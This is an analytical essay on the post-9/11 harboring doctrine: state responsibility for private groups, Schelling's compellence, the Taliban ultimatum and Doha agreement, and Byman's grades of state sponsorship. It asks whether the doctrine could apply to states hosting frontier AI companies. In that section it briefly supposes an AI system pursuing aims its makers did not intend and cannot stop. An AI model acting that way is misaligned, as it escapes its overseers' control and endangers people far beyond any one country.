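# The post-9/11 harboring doctrine and its transfer to states that host AI labs

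## Holding a state answerable for a private group

In September 2001, the United States declared that a state sheltering terrorists shares their guilt. This position, known as the harboring doctrine, is one answer to the older question of what a country can demand of a foreign government when private individuals living in that government's territory do the country serious harm. Lawyers have treated this mainly as a question of responsibility, while students of strategy have focused on threats and when they work.

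In the simplest case, an armed band based in state A crosses the border, blows up a railway station in state B and goes home. B's government threatens to bomb A's airfields unless A arrests the men and closes their camp, rather than pursuing the band itself. A is the host state, the state on whose territory the group operates. B is the coercing state, which threatens or punishes the host to make it act. A's government did not blow up the station and may dislike the band as much as B does, so B needs a reason to hold A answerable. B can claim that the attack was A's own act or that A failed in a duty to prevent it, or it can simply declare A as guilty as the bombers.

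### Three grounds for blaming the host

Attribution is the legal step by which a private person's act counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, set out the rules in *State responsibility* (2001). The Commission noted that lawyers could in theory treat everything done by a state's nationals, residents and registered corporations as the state's own conduct. They avoid this partly to limit a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The general rule is therefore that a state answers only for its organs of government and for others who acted under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. The Commission added a few special cases, such as a state that later adopts a private act as its own. Otherwise, a state is not responsible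 for private conduct as such unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee.

In the railway station case, B would have to show that A's officials sent the band or ran it. It would not be enough that the men slept in A and bought their explosives there, because attribution depends on legal criteria, not on whether A played a causal role. Likewise, a firm's conduct does not become A's because the firm is registered there. How much direction or control suffices is contested and has its own case law.

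B may instead concede that the attack was the band's own and complain about what A's government failed to do. This argument is at least about a century old. In 1923, assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The killing led to a dispute between Italy and Greece, and the Council of the League of Nations put the legal questions to a group of jurists. They answered that a state is responsible for a political crime against foreigners on its territory only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The International Law Commission cited that answer and gave the example of a private crowd that seizes a foreign embassy. The seizure is the crowd's act, but the host government is still responsible if it did not take all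 necessary steps to protect the embassy or to get it back.

The best-known ruling on this duty came in 1949. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and forty-five officers and sailors died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. According to *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a summary by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, the judges found collusion unproved and could not establish who had laid the mines. They still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it must have known of the minefield and had warned nobody.

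In the Corfu Channel case, the judges let Britain rely on inference to show that Albania knew about the mines in its waters, because a victim state cannot easily gather evidence in territory another state controls. They did not presume that a government knows whatever happens on its territory, and the presence of the mines did not by itself shift the burden of proof. Albania had kept a close watch on that coast, and once it knew of the minefield, it protested about the British fleet but never about the mines. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, the minelayers had needed at least two hours, and naval experts who visited the site reported that lookouts with binoculars must have noticed the minelayers in normal weather. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), a teaching text from an institute at New York University's law school, reproduces the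 judgment's principle that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That wording does not cover a host government that did not know and could not have known.

Britain lost on a separate point. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut twenty-two mines. Britain defended the sweep as self-help and as a way to secure the evidence before anyone removed it. The judges unanimously held that it violated Albanian sovereignty and counted Albania's failures only as extenuating circumstances. By that reasoning, even if A neglected its duty, B may still have no right to enter A and deal with the matter itself. Lawyers still dispute whether an armed attack by a private group changes this.

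B can also skip both arguments and announce that it will treat host and group alike. The United States did this in 2001, and other governments have made similar declarations. *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, a late-2018 essay by the political scientist Boaz Atzili, quotes a prominent Israeli minister on Hezbollah, the Shiite armed organisation based in Lebanon. The minister said that in any future war Israel "will not differentiate between the sovereign state of Lebanon and ...". Such a declaration does not rest on evidence that Lebanese officials ran the group or neglected something they could have done. A host that took every reasonable measure and failed has a complete defence under the jurists' rule from the 1920s, but none against a bare declaration of shared guilt. Atzili made much the same complaint about the 2006 war, when, by his account, Israeli leaders said that Lebanon should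 bear the consequences because it *ought* to have stopped Hezbollah, whether or not it could.

A government can make all of these arguments in one speech. They are worth distinguishing because each requires B to prove something different, and a declaration requires almost no proof.

### Why press the host and not the group

It makes sense for B to write to A's government, even though the band did the killing, because that government has police, courts, and authority over every road to the camp, and B has none of these in those hills. A's government also has a great deal to lose, whereas the band owns little that B can usefully threaten, and its members may welcome the fight.

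Atzili described how this reasoning took hold in Israel. In the mid-1990s armed groups were displacing hostile states as the main threat, and attempts to deter such groups directly seldom worked. Pressuring the host state seemed to avoid this problem by moving the conflict onto familiar ground, where Israel could dominate. Atzili thought the policy was mistaken in Lebanon's case. His 2018 book with Wendy Pearlman, *Triadic Coercion*, gave the practice its current name in the academic literature and studied seventy years of Israeli threats against neighbouring states that hosted armed groups.

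The same logic applies outside terrorism. Sobelman (2023) describes it in general terms in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*. A coercer with no direct hold over a resilient target looks for a third party that has one, and presses that party until it turns on the target. In his opening example, from 2017, President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and within about a week his own chief strategist said publicly that there was no military solution. American officials then stepped up pressure on China, which had the economic leverage over North Korea that the United States lacked, and emphasized what China itself would suffer if it did not use that leverage. The target was a government rather than a private group, but China's position was the same as A's.

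All this assumes that A's government can do what B demands. Often it cannot, and then B is punishing a government that has no way to comply.

### Deterrence, compellence, punishment and denial

Strategists distinguish between deterring and compelling, and a state may try to do either when it threatens another state over a private group. To deter is to keep someone from acting, as in "let a camp open in those hills and we will bomb your airfields." To compel is to make someone act, as in "close the camp by Friday or we will bomb your airfields." The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for the second kind of threat in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no settled term for it.

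Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence, for reasons that apply directly to host states. A state that deters can make its threat and wait, ideally forever, because the other side has to move first. A state that compels has to move first, and often has to start the punishment and continue it until the other side gives in, so it must choose a punishment that it can itself tolerate for that long. Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the host enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Schelling also observed that "do nothing" is a simple demand, while "cooperate" is open-ended. If state B demands that host state A arrest two named men, A can tell when it has done enough. If B demands that A stop harboring terrorists, A may not be able to tell, and B can always ask for more.

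A threat must come with what Schelling called assurances, because it gives the other side a choice only if compliance brings safety. A has to believe that its airfields will be safe once it closes the camp, and that B will not return next month with more demands. A deterring state shows good faith every day that it does not attack, but a state demanding action has much less to show in advance, apart from a long record of keeping its word.

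Compellence can work without military force. In June 1945, French troops under de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended wholly on those supplies, so they withdrew.

A single act can serve both purposes, each for a different audience. When B bombs A's airfields because of a camp A already hosts, it is trying to compel A. It may also be trying to deter the governments of C and D, which have no camps yet and are watching. So B might carry out a punishment that is unlikely to change A's behavior, and might even consider it a success.

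The second pair of terms, denial and punishment, describes how a threat works on its recipient. Denial persuades an opponent that an attempt will fail, while punishment persuades him that he will suffer for it even if it succeeds. B practises denial when it fences the border and guards its stations well enough that the band expects to achieve nothing. It practises punishment when it threatens to bomb something after an attack. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that most deterrence combines the two. The study also pointed out that the penalty need not be military. Governments threaten economic sanctions and diplomatic exclusion, and in nuclear diplomacy the United States has usually combined mostly non-military threats with offers of benefits and security assurances.

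Pressure on a host state combines punishment and denial in an unusual way. B punishes A, or threatens to, so that A will carry out the denial by sending police to shut the band's camp. If B gives up on A and sends its own troops to destroy the camp, it is using what strategists call brute force, not coercion, and A's willingness to help no longer matters.

### Frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, reason, produce software and carry out tasks across many fields. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. Most such companies are privately owned. Governments regulate them, buy from them and sometimes subsidise them, but do not usually direct their research. Some researchers, including people who work at these companies, think the work endangers people far beyond the host country's borders. One fear is misuse. A novice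 anywhere in the world could buy access to a model, or steal it, and use it to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The other fear is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Many other researchers consider these fears exaggerated or premature. But if the fears are even partly justified, many of the people at risk live in countries that have no say over the company's conduct.

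Applied to AI, the doctrine would put a company in the place of the armed group. The company has offices, lawyers and customers, it breaks no law of state A, and A's government may well be proud of it. State B fears what the company is building but has no authority over it. Could B treat A as the United States said in 2001 it would treat states that shelter terrorists? B might try to do this by argument alone, by putting A on a list of offending states with fixed penalties, or under a treaty in which A had promised to keep its companies within agreed limits. This comparison seems to have no settled literature, so anyone testing it has to work from the record of the doctrine against armed groups and from proposals for AI agreements, most of which were written with other precedents in mind.

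## The doctrine as stated in 2001 and used against the Taliban

President George W. Bush first stated the harboring doctrine on the evening of September 11, 2001, after hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon that morning. Over the next year he, Congress and the UN Security Council produced several more versions, which differ in who is blamed and what is threatened. The United States first applied the doctrine to the Taliban, the Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network, which had carried out the attacks.

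### American warnings before 2001

American officials had been moving toward the idea for years. In October 1984, a year after a suicide bomber killed 241 people at the US Marine base in Beirut, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, spoke about terrorism at a New York synagogue. He argued that the United States had to go beyond passive defense and consider prevention, preemption and retaliation, and that it could not always wait for evidence that would satisfy an American court. His main concern was governments that used terrorists as a weapon. By January 1986 he had widened his focus, and told an audience at the National Defense University that international law did not forbid force against states that "support, train, and harbor terrorists or guerrillas."

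Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998. According to *George W. Bush's Address to the Nation on September 11, 2001*, in Milestone Documents in American History (2008), President Clinton responded on August 20 with cruise missile strikes on four al-Qaeda training sites in Afghanistan. He also struck a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. That evening he said the United States had warned both countries for years to stop harboring terrorist groups, and that countries that persistently host terrorists "have no right to be safe havens."

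Clinton's claim was narrower than Bush's would be. It meant that a host that lost its right to be a safe haven had to accept missile strikes on the group it sheltered. In Afghanistan, Clinton hit the camps but not Taliban ministries or troops, and he did not call the Taliban guilty of the bombings. His position was closer to what lawyers now call "unwilling or unable," the claim that a victim state may use force on a host's territory if the host will not or cannot stop the group.

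American diplomats told Taliban officials several times over the next three years that Washington would hold them responsible for further attacks. In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen and killed seventeen sailors. Neither Clinton nor Bush used force against Afghanistan in response, so in September 2001 the Taliban's experience gave them little reason to expect an invasion.

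### Who wrote the sentence

In his short *Address to the Nation on the Terrorist Attacks*, Bush (2001) mostly expressed grief and reassured the country. Near the end, he said he had directed the intelligence and law enforcement agencies to find those responsible, and he promised to "make no distinction" between the terrorists behind the attacks and "those who harbor them." He named no group or country. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, officials were already saying privately that they suspected bin Laden, and the Afghan government had rejected the accusation.

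The September 11 speech went through fewer hands than major speeches normally do. John McConnell, a White House speechwriter, told an oral history project at Southern Methodist University that policy experts usually gave the writers "all kinds of input" at the start. The chief speechwriter, Michael Gerson, never reached the White House that day. In the Los Angeles Times' *Mike Gerson*, he recalled spending two hours on a highway near the Pentagon, where he wrote down some thoughts and sent them to Karen Hughes, the president's counselor, who "eventually organized the whole thing." According to the White House History Quarterly, McConnell and two colleagues, David Frum and Matthew Scully, worked from an office at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. Frum later complained that Hughes threw out the team's draft and wrote her own.

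The participants disagree about where the harboring line came from. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security advisor, and Hughes told a Hoover Institution panel that they had settled on a calm speech with no explicit declaration of war, and that Bush then added the line himself. Rice called it "a policy decision." She gave a slightly different order of events in an interview for the Washington Post's *9/11* (2021). Bush had asked for reassurance and no policy, his staff asked whether he wanted the harboring line, and Rice asked him whether he was sure. He told her that he needed to give that warning that night. *Who's in Charge?*, a review in The Nation, points out that two early books give other accounts. Bob Woodward credited Bush with the word "harbor," while Frum wrote that he had put the thought into every draft. These accounts could all be roughly true, since Frum may have supplied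 the idea and Bush may have insisted on keeping it when most of the draft was cut.

The accounts of who was consulted are harder to reconcile. Woodward reported that Bush did not speak to Vice President Cheney, Secretary of State Powell or Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld, and that Powell "had not been involved." Rice remembered that someone asked her to make sure that "Colin and Don and others were comfortable with that line," but she did not say what they answered. Powell had been in Peru that morning, and the 9/11 Commission Report places him at the National Security Council meeting that followed the speech. A photograph in the National Archives' *911* (2001) shows Bush reviewing the text with his lawyer, his press secretary, his chief of staff, Hughes and Rice. Even by Rice's account, then, Powell and Rumsfeld had at most a chance to object to a finished sentence. Rice said that Bush decided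 on it "in a few minutes standing in the Oval Office," and nobody in these accounts recalls asking which governments it would cover.

The speech as a whole disappointed people. The New York Times Magazine (2001) called it too slight for the events. The harboring line got attention, however. It covered only the hosts of the people behind that day's attacks, but listeners at once began to widen it. That night, in *Bush*, Sergeant Kathleen Rhem of the Pentagon's press service (Rhem, 2001) described it as a warning to countries that "turn a blind eye" to terrorists within their borders. Rice and Hughes later remembered it as "if you harbor a terrorist, we will treat you as a terrorist," which would cover the host of any terrorist anywhere.

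### From a speech to a statute, a resolution and a strategy

Congress kept to that narrower scope, refusing the White House's request for authority to deter and preempt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. On September 14 it passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Bush signed four days later. The law let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons he determined had planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or had harbored those who did. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, was the only member to vote no, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Vows Firm 'Justice,' Lists Demands to Taliban* (2001) noted.

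The Authorization gives the doctrine a basis in American law, which a speech could not. It allows the same force against those who harbored the attackers as against those who planned the attack, and it leaves the president to determine who did either. Congress set no standard of evidence and did not say whether a government had to know whom it was sheltering.

Bush ordered a longer speech on Monday, September 17, and this time a member of the National Security Council staff sat with the writers (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Three days later, in *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, Bush (2001) went well past the authority Congress had just given him. He said the war would not end until the United States had defeated "every terrorist group of global reach," and that the United States would pursue nations that provided "aid or safe haven to terrorism." From that day, it would regard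 any nation that "continues to harbor or support terrorism" as a hostile regime.

The word "continues" left room to excuse past support for terrorists. Some officials had proposed carrying the war to Iraq and Syria for such support, but the Los Angeles Times interpreted the speech as in effect an amnesty for governments with that history if they joined the American campaign. The phrase "global reach" also excluded guerrillas who fought only at home. The newspaper reported that a few White House aides were already trying out the name "Bush Doctrine."

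On September 28 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which the United States had proposed and which binds every member of the United Nations. States must refrain from any support, "active or passive," to people involved in terrorist acts, deny safe haven to those who plan, finance or commit such acts, and prevent them from using the state's territory against other states. The Council did not define terrorism, so each government could decide whom these duties covered. The resolution also does not equate a state that harbors terrorists with the terrorists themselves. A government that breaks it has failed in a duty to the United Nations and has to explain itself to a committee the Council set up to receive reports.

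The administration restated the doctrine a year later in the National Security Strategy of September 2002, a document that presidents publish to explain their foreign policy. It says the United States makes no distinction between terrorists and those who "knowingly harbor or provide aid to them."

| Text | Host's conduct | Must the host know? | Groups covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
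| Shultz, October 1984 | Sponsoring or backing | Implied by sponsorship | Terrorists with state backing | Prevention, preemption or retaliation, for consideration |
| Clinton, August 20, 1998 | "Persistently" hosting | Implied by years of warnings | Bin Laden's network | Loss of the right to be a safe haven |
| Bush, September 11, 2001 | "Harbor" | Not stated | That day's attackers | "No distinction"; no penalty named |
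| Authorization for Use of Military Force, September 18, 2001 | "Aided" or "harbored" | Not stated; the president decides the facts | Those behind September 11 | All necessary and appropriate force |
| Bush, September 20, 2001 | "Harbor or support" | Not stated, though "continues" implies notice | Terrorist groups of global reach | Treatment as a hostile regime |
| Resolution 1373, September 28, 2001 | Active or passive support; safe haven | Not stated for the duties on safe haven and territory | All terrorism, undefined | A binding duty and reports to a committee |
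| National Security Strategy, September 2002 | "Knowingly harbor or provide aid" | Yes | Terrorists generally, those of global reach first | "No distinction" |

The doctrine did not include the word "knowingly" until 2002. Without it, the doctrine could cover nearly every country. Bush told Congress that there were thousands of terrorists in more than 60 countries. Rice recalled in 2021 that one of the hijackers had telephoned Afghanistan from San Diego a few days before the attacks, and that American agencies had not known he was there. Nobody would say that the United States had harbored him. In ordinary English, "harbor" suggests a host who knows his guest, which may be why nobody added "knowingly" at first. But Rhem's phrase "turn a blind eye" shows how quickly the meaning can extend to governments that merely fail to look. The 2002 wording brought the doctrine back near the Corfu Channel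 rule, which also depends on what the host knew.

### Two years of sanctions

The Taliban were under international pressure over bin Laden well before September 2001. He had moved to Afghanistan in 1996, after Sudan expelled him. The United States sought his surrender after the embassy bombings, and in November 1998 the Taliban's chief justice closed an inquiry by announcing that nobody had produced evidence against him. Clinton imposed sanctions on the Taliban in July 1999.

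The Security Council followed in October with Resolution 1267, which demanded that the Taliban turn bin Laden over to a country that had indicted him, or to one that would arrest him and bring him to justice. If the Taliban did not comply within a month, member states had to freeze Taliban funds and keep Taliban aircraft from taking off or landing on their territory. The measures would end once the secretary-general reported that the Taliban had complied.

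In Resolution 1333, from December 2000, the Council also demanded that the Taliban close the camps where terrorists trained. It banned arms sales to Taliban territory but not to the Taliban's Afghan enemies, and ordered governments to close Taliban offices abroad. China and Malaysia abstained.

By Schelling's standards for compellence, the 1999 resolution was a fairly good threat. Its main demand concerned one man, so both sides could tell whether the Taliban had met it. The resolution also set a deadline and promised to lift the measures if the Taliban complied. It still failed, probably because the punishment was too weak. Few Taliban leaders depended on foreign bank accounts or air travel, while giving up a guest they regarded as a hero of the war against the Soviet Union would have lost them support at home. Bush's later threat carried an enormous punishment but had much vaguer terms.

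### The ultimatum of September 20

The State Department was originally supposed to deliver the ultimatum. Woodward reported that Bush decided it made more sense to do it himself, and he did so before both houses of Congress and a worldwide television audience.

Bush demanded that the Taliban deliver all the leaders of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan to the United States, release the foreigners they had unjustly imprisoned, and protect foreign journalists, diplomats and aid workers. They also had to close every training camp immediately and permanently, give American inspectors full access to the camps, and hand over "every terrorist and every person in their support structure" to appropriate authorities. "These demands are not open to negotiation or discussion," he said. "They will hand over the terrorists, or they will share in their fate."

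Bush gave Congress a stronger justification than anything he had said on September 11. He accused the Taliban of "sponsoring and sheltering and supplying terrorists" and said that "by aiding and abetting murder, the Taliban regime is committing murder." The charge now included active help as well as shelter. He also said that al-Qaeda's leaders helped the Taliban control most of Afghanistan. The Taliban were an unusually strong case for the doctrine because they were al-Qaeda's partners, whereas many hosts merely put up with a group they would rather be without.

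In 1999 the Security Council would have accepted bin Laden's surrender to a suitable third country, but in 2001 Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden and all the other al-Qaeda leaders to the United States. The Los Angeles Times judged at once that this went far beyond any concession the Taliban had agreed to consider.

Inspectors could check some of the demands, for example by seeing whether a camp was empty. But the Taliban could never have shown that they had handed over every person in the terrorists' support structure, which might have included their own officials, since Bush had just accused the regime of supplying terrorists. He told them to "act immediately" but set no deadline. He implied that they would escape al-Qaeda's fate if they obeyed, but he did not say that they could stay in power, and in the same speech he condemned them for jailing Afghans and keeping girls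 out of school. A Taliban leader who wanted to comply could not be sure that doing so would save him.

### What the Taliban offered

On the day of the speech, a council of Afghan clerics asked the government to persuade bin Laden to leave the country voluntarily. American officials said this was not enough. On September 21, the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, said his government would not hand over bin Laden without evidence. The United States was pressing Pakistan to break with the Taliban, and Pakistani envoys carried the American message to the Taliban's supreme leader, Mullah Omar, without success.

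The request for evidence was awkward for Washington. Bush had said in his speech that the evidence "all points to" al-Qaeda, but as the Los Angeles Times noted, he offered nothing detailed or concrete against bin Laden. The British government published a summary of the case on October 4, warning that it was not meant to stand up in court.

On October 7, shortly before the bombing began, the Taliban offered to detain bin Laden and try him in Afghanistan under Islamic law if the United States made a formal request. The White House refused. A week into the air campaign, a senior Taliban minister, Haji Abdul Kabir, said the Taliban would discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the United States stopped bombing and supplied evidence. Bush answered that there was no need to discuss innocence or guilt, because "we know he's guilty."

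Whether the United States threw away a real chance here is still debatable. The argument that it did rests mainly on Kabir's offer. The Security Council had demanded a handover to a third country in 1999, and the Taliban had not publicly conceded this much before. When the target of coercion starts to make concessions, the coercing state would normally try to find out how far it will go.

There are good reasons to doubt it, though. The Taliban had been asking for evidence since 1998, and their chief justice had already dismissed the matter once. A trial in Kabul would have put bin Laden before judges who answered to his protectors. None of the offers dealt with the other al-Qaeda leaders or the camps. Mullah Omar, who had the final say, is not known to have endorsed Kabir's proposal. The Bush administration also saw delay as dangerous. In Rev's transcript of a 25th-anniversary conversation,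 *Bush and Rice Remember 9/11* (2026), Rice described a daily list of threats that had grown overnight to about the size of a phone book, and Bush said that the country could not sit and hope that no second attack was coming.

Bush also said in that conversation that he had always seen September 11 as war, not as a law enforcement event. In a war, a country doesn't have to prove its case to the enemy's host before attacking, so he considered the Taliban's request for evidence irrelevant. Yet on September 11 he had spoken of law enforcement agencies finding the culprits and bringing them "to justice," and nine days later he was still demanding that the Taliban hand over suspects, as a government would in a criminal matter. The Taliban responded in the same terms, perhaps cynically, but the US government was no longer treating the attacks as a criminal matter.

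On October 11, four days into the bombing, Bush told a press conference that the Taliban still had a second chance, and that if they gave up bin Laden and his people he would reconsider what he was doing to their country. This was the closest he came to an explicit assurance, and he gave it only after the punishment had begun. He also offered the Taliban no way to test it, such as a pause in the bombing.

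### The war

On October 7, the American ambassador to the United Nations, John Negroponte, notified the Security Council by letter that the United States had begun to use force in self-defense. He made a more careful claim than the president had made to Congress, writing that the attacks and the continuing threat from al-Qaeda had "been made possible by the decision of the Taliban regime" to let al-Qaeda use the territory it controlled as a base. He wrote that the Taliban had refused to change that policy despite every effort by the United States and others. He did not allege that the Taliban had ordered the attacks or known of them in advance. He also reserved the possibility of further action against "other organizations and other States." Lawyers still argue about whether a government's decision to allow a base can justify a war against it.

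The letter contains two ideas of harboring. The first is that without the host there would have been no base and so no attack. The second is that the Taliban chose to allow the base and kept allowing it after several warnings. A government that lacked the power to close the camps would fit only the first description, but Washington could claim that the Taliban fit both.

The bombing started the same day. The United States sent few ground troops at first and relied on air power, special forces and the Taliban's Afghan opponents, mainly the Northern Alliance, a coalition that still held the northeast. Mazar-i-Sharif, the main city of the north, fell on November 9 and Kabul on November 13. The Taliban gave up Kandahar, their last stronghold, in early December, and an interim government under Hamid Karzai took office later that month. Miller writes in *Address to a Joint Session of Congress and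 The American People* that the Taliban did not deliver the terrorists and that within weeks the United States had overthrown them.

It is not clear when the aim changed from making the Taliban act to removing them. According to Woodward, Bush asked his advisers who would run Afghanistan on October 4, three days before the bombing, when the United States was still nominally waiting for the Taliban to comply. Rice thought he had raised a crucial matter that the rest of them had not yet considered. Coercion ended once the Northern Alliance entered Kabul, because a government that has lost its capital cannot arrest anyone or close a camp. The United States was now hunting al-Qaeda directly.

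The ultimatum failed to get bin Laden. He escaped in December 2001, and American forces killed him in Pakistan almost ten years later, long after they had overthrown the Taliban government. The war did close the camps, but this took military force and a twenty-year occupation. The surviving Taliban leaders regrouped, mostly in Pakistan, and came back as insurgents. Neither outcome shows whether the threat deterred other governments from taking in such groups.

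### The same regime, twenty years later

On February 29, 2020, in Doha, the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban, which it had overthrown. American and allied forces would leave Afghanistan within fourteen months. In return, the Taliban promised not to let any individual or group, including al-Qaeda, use Afghan soil to threaten the security of the United States and its allies. They also promised not to host such groups and to prevent them from recruiting, training and raising money. The agreement oddly referred throughout to the Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan, "which is not recognized by the United States as a state," even though the Taliban were promising to police a country.

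The Doha terms were far milder than those of 2001. Bush had demanded that the Taliban hand people over and open the camps to inspectors, all at once. In Doha the Taliban agreed to restrain their guests, but the published text did not require them to surrender anyone or break publicly with al-Qaeda. It also named no penalty for failure, though it implied that the US might stop its withdrawal, which was no longer possible once the withdrawal was complete.

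The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, and the last American troops left two weeks later. In an interview that September, Rice thought the United States should withhold recognition as its "last card." She found it hard to believe the United States would ever recognize the government that had harbored the killers of September 11.

Ayman al-Zawahiri was bin Laden's deputy in 2001 and led al-Qaeda after bin Laden's death. By 2022 he was living with his family in a house in central Kabul. On July 31 an American drone killed him with two missiles as he stood on the balcony. American officials said senior figures in the Haqqani network, a powerful faction within the Taliban, had known he was there. Secretary of State Antony Blinken accused the Taliban of grossly violating the Doha agreement by sheltering him.

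The wording of 2001 should have easily covered this case. The regime and the group were the same as in 2001, and the man the Taliban sheltered had helped lead al-Qaeda at the time of the attacks. The Authorization for Use of Military Force was still law. Yet President Biden issued no ultimatum and struck no Taliban targets. American officials did say they would not soon return Afghanistan's frozen foreign reserves to its central bank, and in September the United States moved $3.5 billion of them into a fund in Switzerland, out of the Taliban's reach. By October, American and Taliban officials were reportedly meeting in Doha again.

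Several things had changed since 2001. The drone reached Zawahiri without his hosts' help, so Washington no longer needed to coerce them. The United States had just ended a long war in the same country and did not want another. Most important, nobody had traced a new attack on Americans to Kabul. Washington had also stopped short of war between 1998 and September 2001, when the Taliban harbored bin Laden openly despite repeated warnings and two lethal attacks. It responded with one round of missile strikes and then sanctions, and went to war with the Taliban only after al-Qaeda had killed nearly three thousand people in one morning. In practice, harboring made the Taliban liable for an attack once it had happened but did not by itself lead to war. The case of one regime cannot show how Washington would treat another host.

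In 2022 the Taliban said their leadership had not known that Zawahiri had come to Kabul or was staying there, and they condemned the American strike as a breach of the Doha agreement. If true, their claim of ignorance would have been a complete defense under the 2002 Strategy, which applied to those who "knowingly" harbored terrorists. American officials plainly did not believe it.

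## Sponsoring, tolerating and failing to stop a group

Bush's promise to make no distinction between terrorists and those who harbor them also treated all harborers alike, although governments host armed groups in very different ways. Some arm a group and pick its targets, some let their citizens send it money, and some don't know it is there.

In *Deadly Connections*, first published in 2005, Daniel Byman, a Georgetown University political scientist who had worked on the official inquiries into September 11, defined state sponsorship as a government's intentional help to a terrorist group, whether with its violence, its politics or its survival (Byman 2007). Because intention is often unclear, he also separated active from passive sponsors. *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman 2005) describes an active sponsor as one that deliberately decides to help, often with arms, money, training or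 sanctuary. A passive sponsor gives the group nothing itself but knowingly lets it shelter, recruit or raise money, and either could have stopped this or chose not to acquire the means. The help often comes instead from merchants, political parties or religious charities.

Whether a host state is judged to sponsor a group, tolerate it or fail to stop it therefore depends on what the state gives the group, what it knows and what it could do. Anyone judging a state that hosts an AI company would have to ask much the same questions.

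| Grade | What the state gives | What it knows | What it could do | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and arming | Weapons, training, money, sometimes orders | A great deal, since it takes part | Stop its own help | Iran and Hezbollah |
| Deliberate safe haven | Territory and protection | Who its guests are | Expel them, perhaps at a high price | The Taliban and al-Qaeda |
| Tolerated fundraising and recruitment | Nothing directly | That people in the country are helping | Stop them, or build the means to | Saudi Arabia and al-Qaeda before 2001 |
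| Ignorance | Nothing | Little or nothing | Perhaps a lot, if it knew | Indonesia and al-Qaeda before 2001 |
| Incapacity | Nothing | Sometimes a lot | Too little, even if it tries | Somalia and al-Qaeda |

Byman counted the first two as active sponsorship and the third as passive. In his work on passive sponsors, he did not count the last two as sponsorship.

### Where the grades blur

Iran is the clearest case of active sponsorship. Byman (2005) wrote in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* that Tehran "armed, trained, organized, and at times directed" Hezbollah, and he credited Iranian help with turning a disorganized band into one of the most formidable guerrilla forces in history. But even an active sponsor may not fully control its client. Many groups make their own decisions, and some have turned on the governments that paid them.

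Byman listed sanctuary under both active and passive support. Inviting a group in and protecting its camps is active support, while merely leaving the group alone is passive, although the camps may look the same from the air. The Taliban gave active support. In return, bin Laden channeled tens of millions of dollars a year to them, about twice their official budget, and al-Qaeda trained fighters for their civil war. Charters (2006), in *Deadly Connections*, a review of Byman's book, concluded that the Taliban had become too dependent on al-Qaeda to give it up, if they even wished to.

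The Saudi government, by contrast, was al-Qaeda's enemy. Bin Laden denounced the royal family, and it had reportedly tried to have him killed in Sudan. Yet Saudis gave al-Qaeda a lot of money, much of it through charities that spent most of their funds on mosques, schools and relief. Byman wrote that the government tolerated this because Islamist causes abroad were popular, the royal family relied on clerics for its legitimacy, and officials thought they had already dealt with al-Qaeda at home. The kingdom also collected no taxes from its citizens, so it often lacked the financial records needed to find the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Saudi Arabia*, the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or senior officials individually, had funded al-Qaeda, but it thought that charities with significant government sponsorship may have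 diverted money to the group.

Rich democracies can also be passive sponsors. From the 1970s, Irish-American organizations raised millions of dollars for the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. American supporters also sent it several hundred weapons a year, a lot for a force that averaged perhaps 500 full-time fighters in the 1970s and fewer in the 1980s. The FBI ignored this for part of the 1970s. An American judge refused to extradite an IRA member who had killed a British soldier, ruling that the crime was political.

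Byman treated such laws as a limit on capacity, because they protected fundraising and political activity that indirectly helped the IRA. But a government can remove such limits by changing its laws. In 1986, the Reagan administration helped push through a treaty with Britain under which violent acts no longer counted as political offenses.

For this reason Byman graded passive support too. At the high end, a government knows about a group and could crush it but doesn't. At the low end, it misjudges the danger or deliberately avoids creating the police forces and laws it would need to stop the group. He left out Spain, which fought Basque terrorists but failed to defeat them, and states such as Somalia and Tajikistan, which were too weak to try.

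According to Ganor's (2009) review, Byman's book *Deadly Connections* used a longer scheme that divided hosts into strong, weak, lukewarm, antagonistic and passive supporters, plus "unwilling hosts" that are too weak to stop the group. A weak supporter may be as committed as a strong one but have less to give, and an antagonistic supporter helps a group in order to control it. These categories are useful for working out how to influence a host, but they do not rank guilt, because a poor government that sends ten rifles has made the same choice as a rich one that sends a thousand.

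### Proving what a host knew

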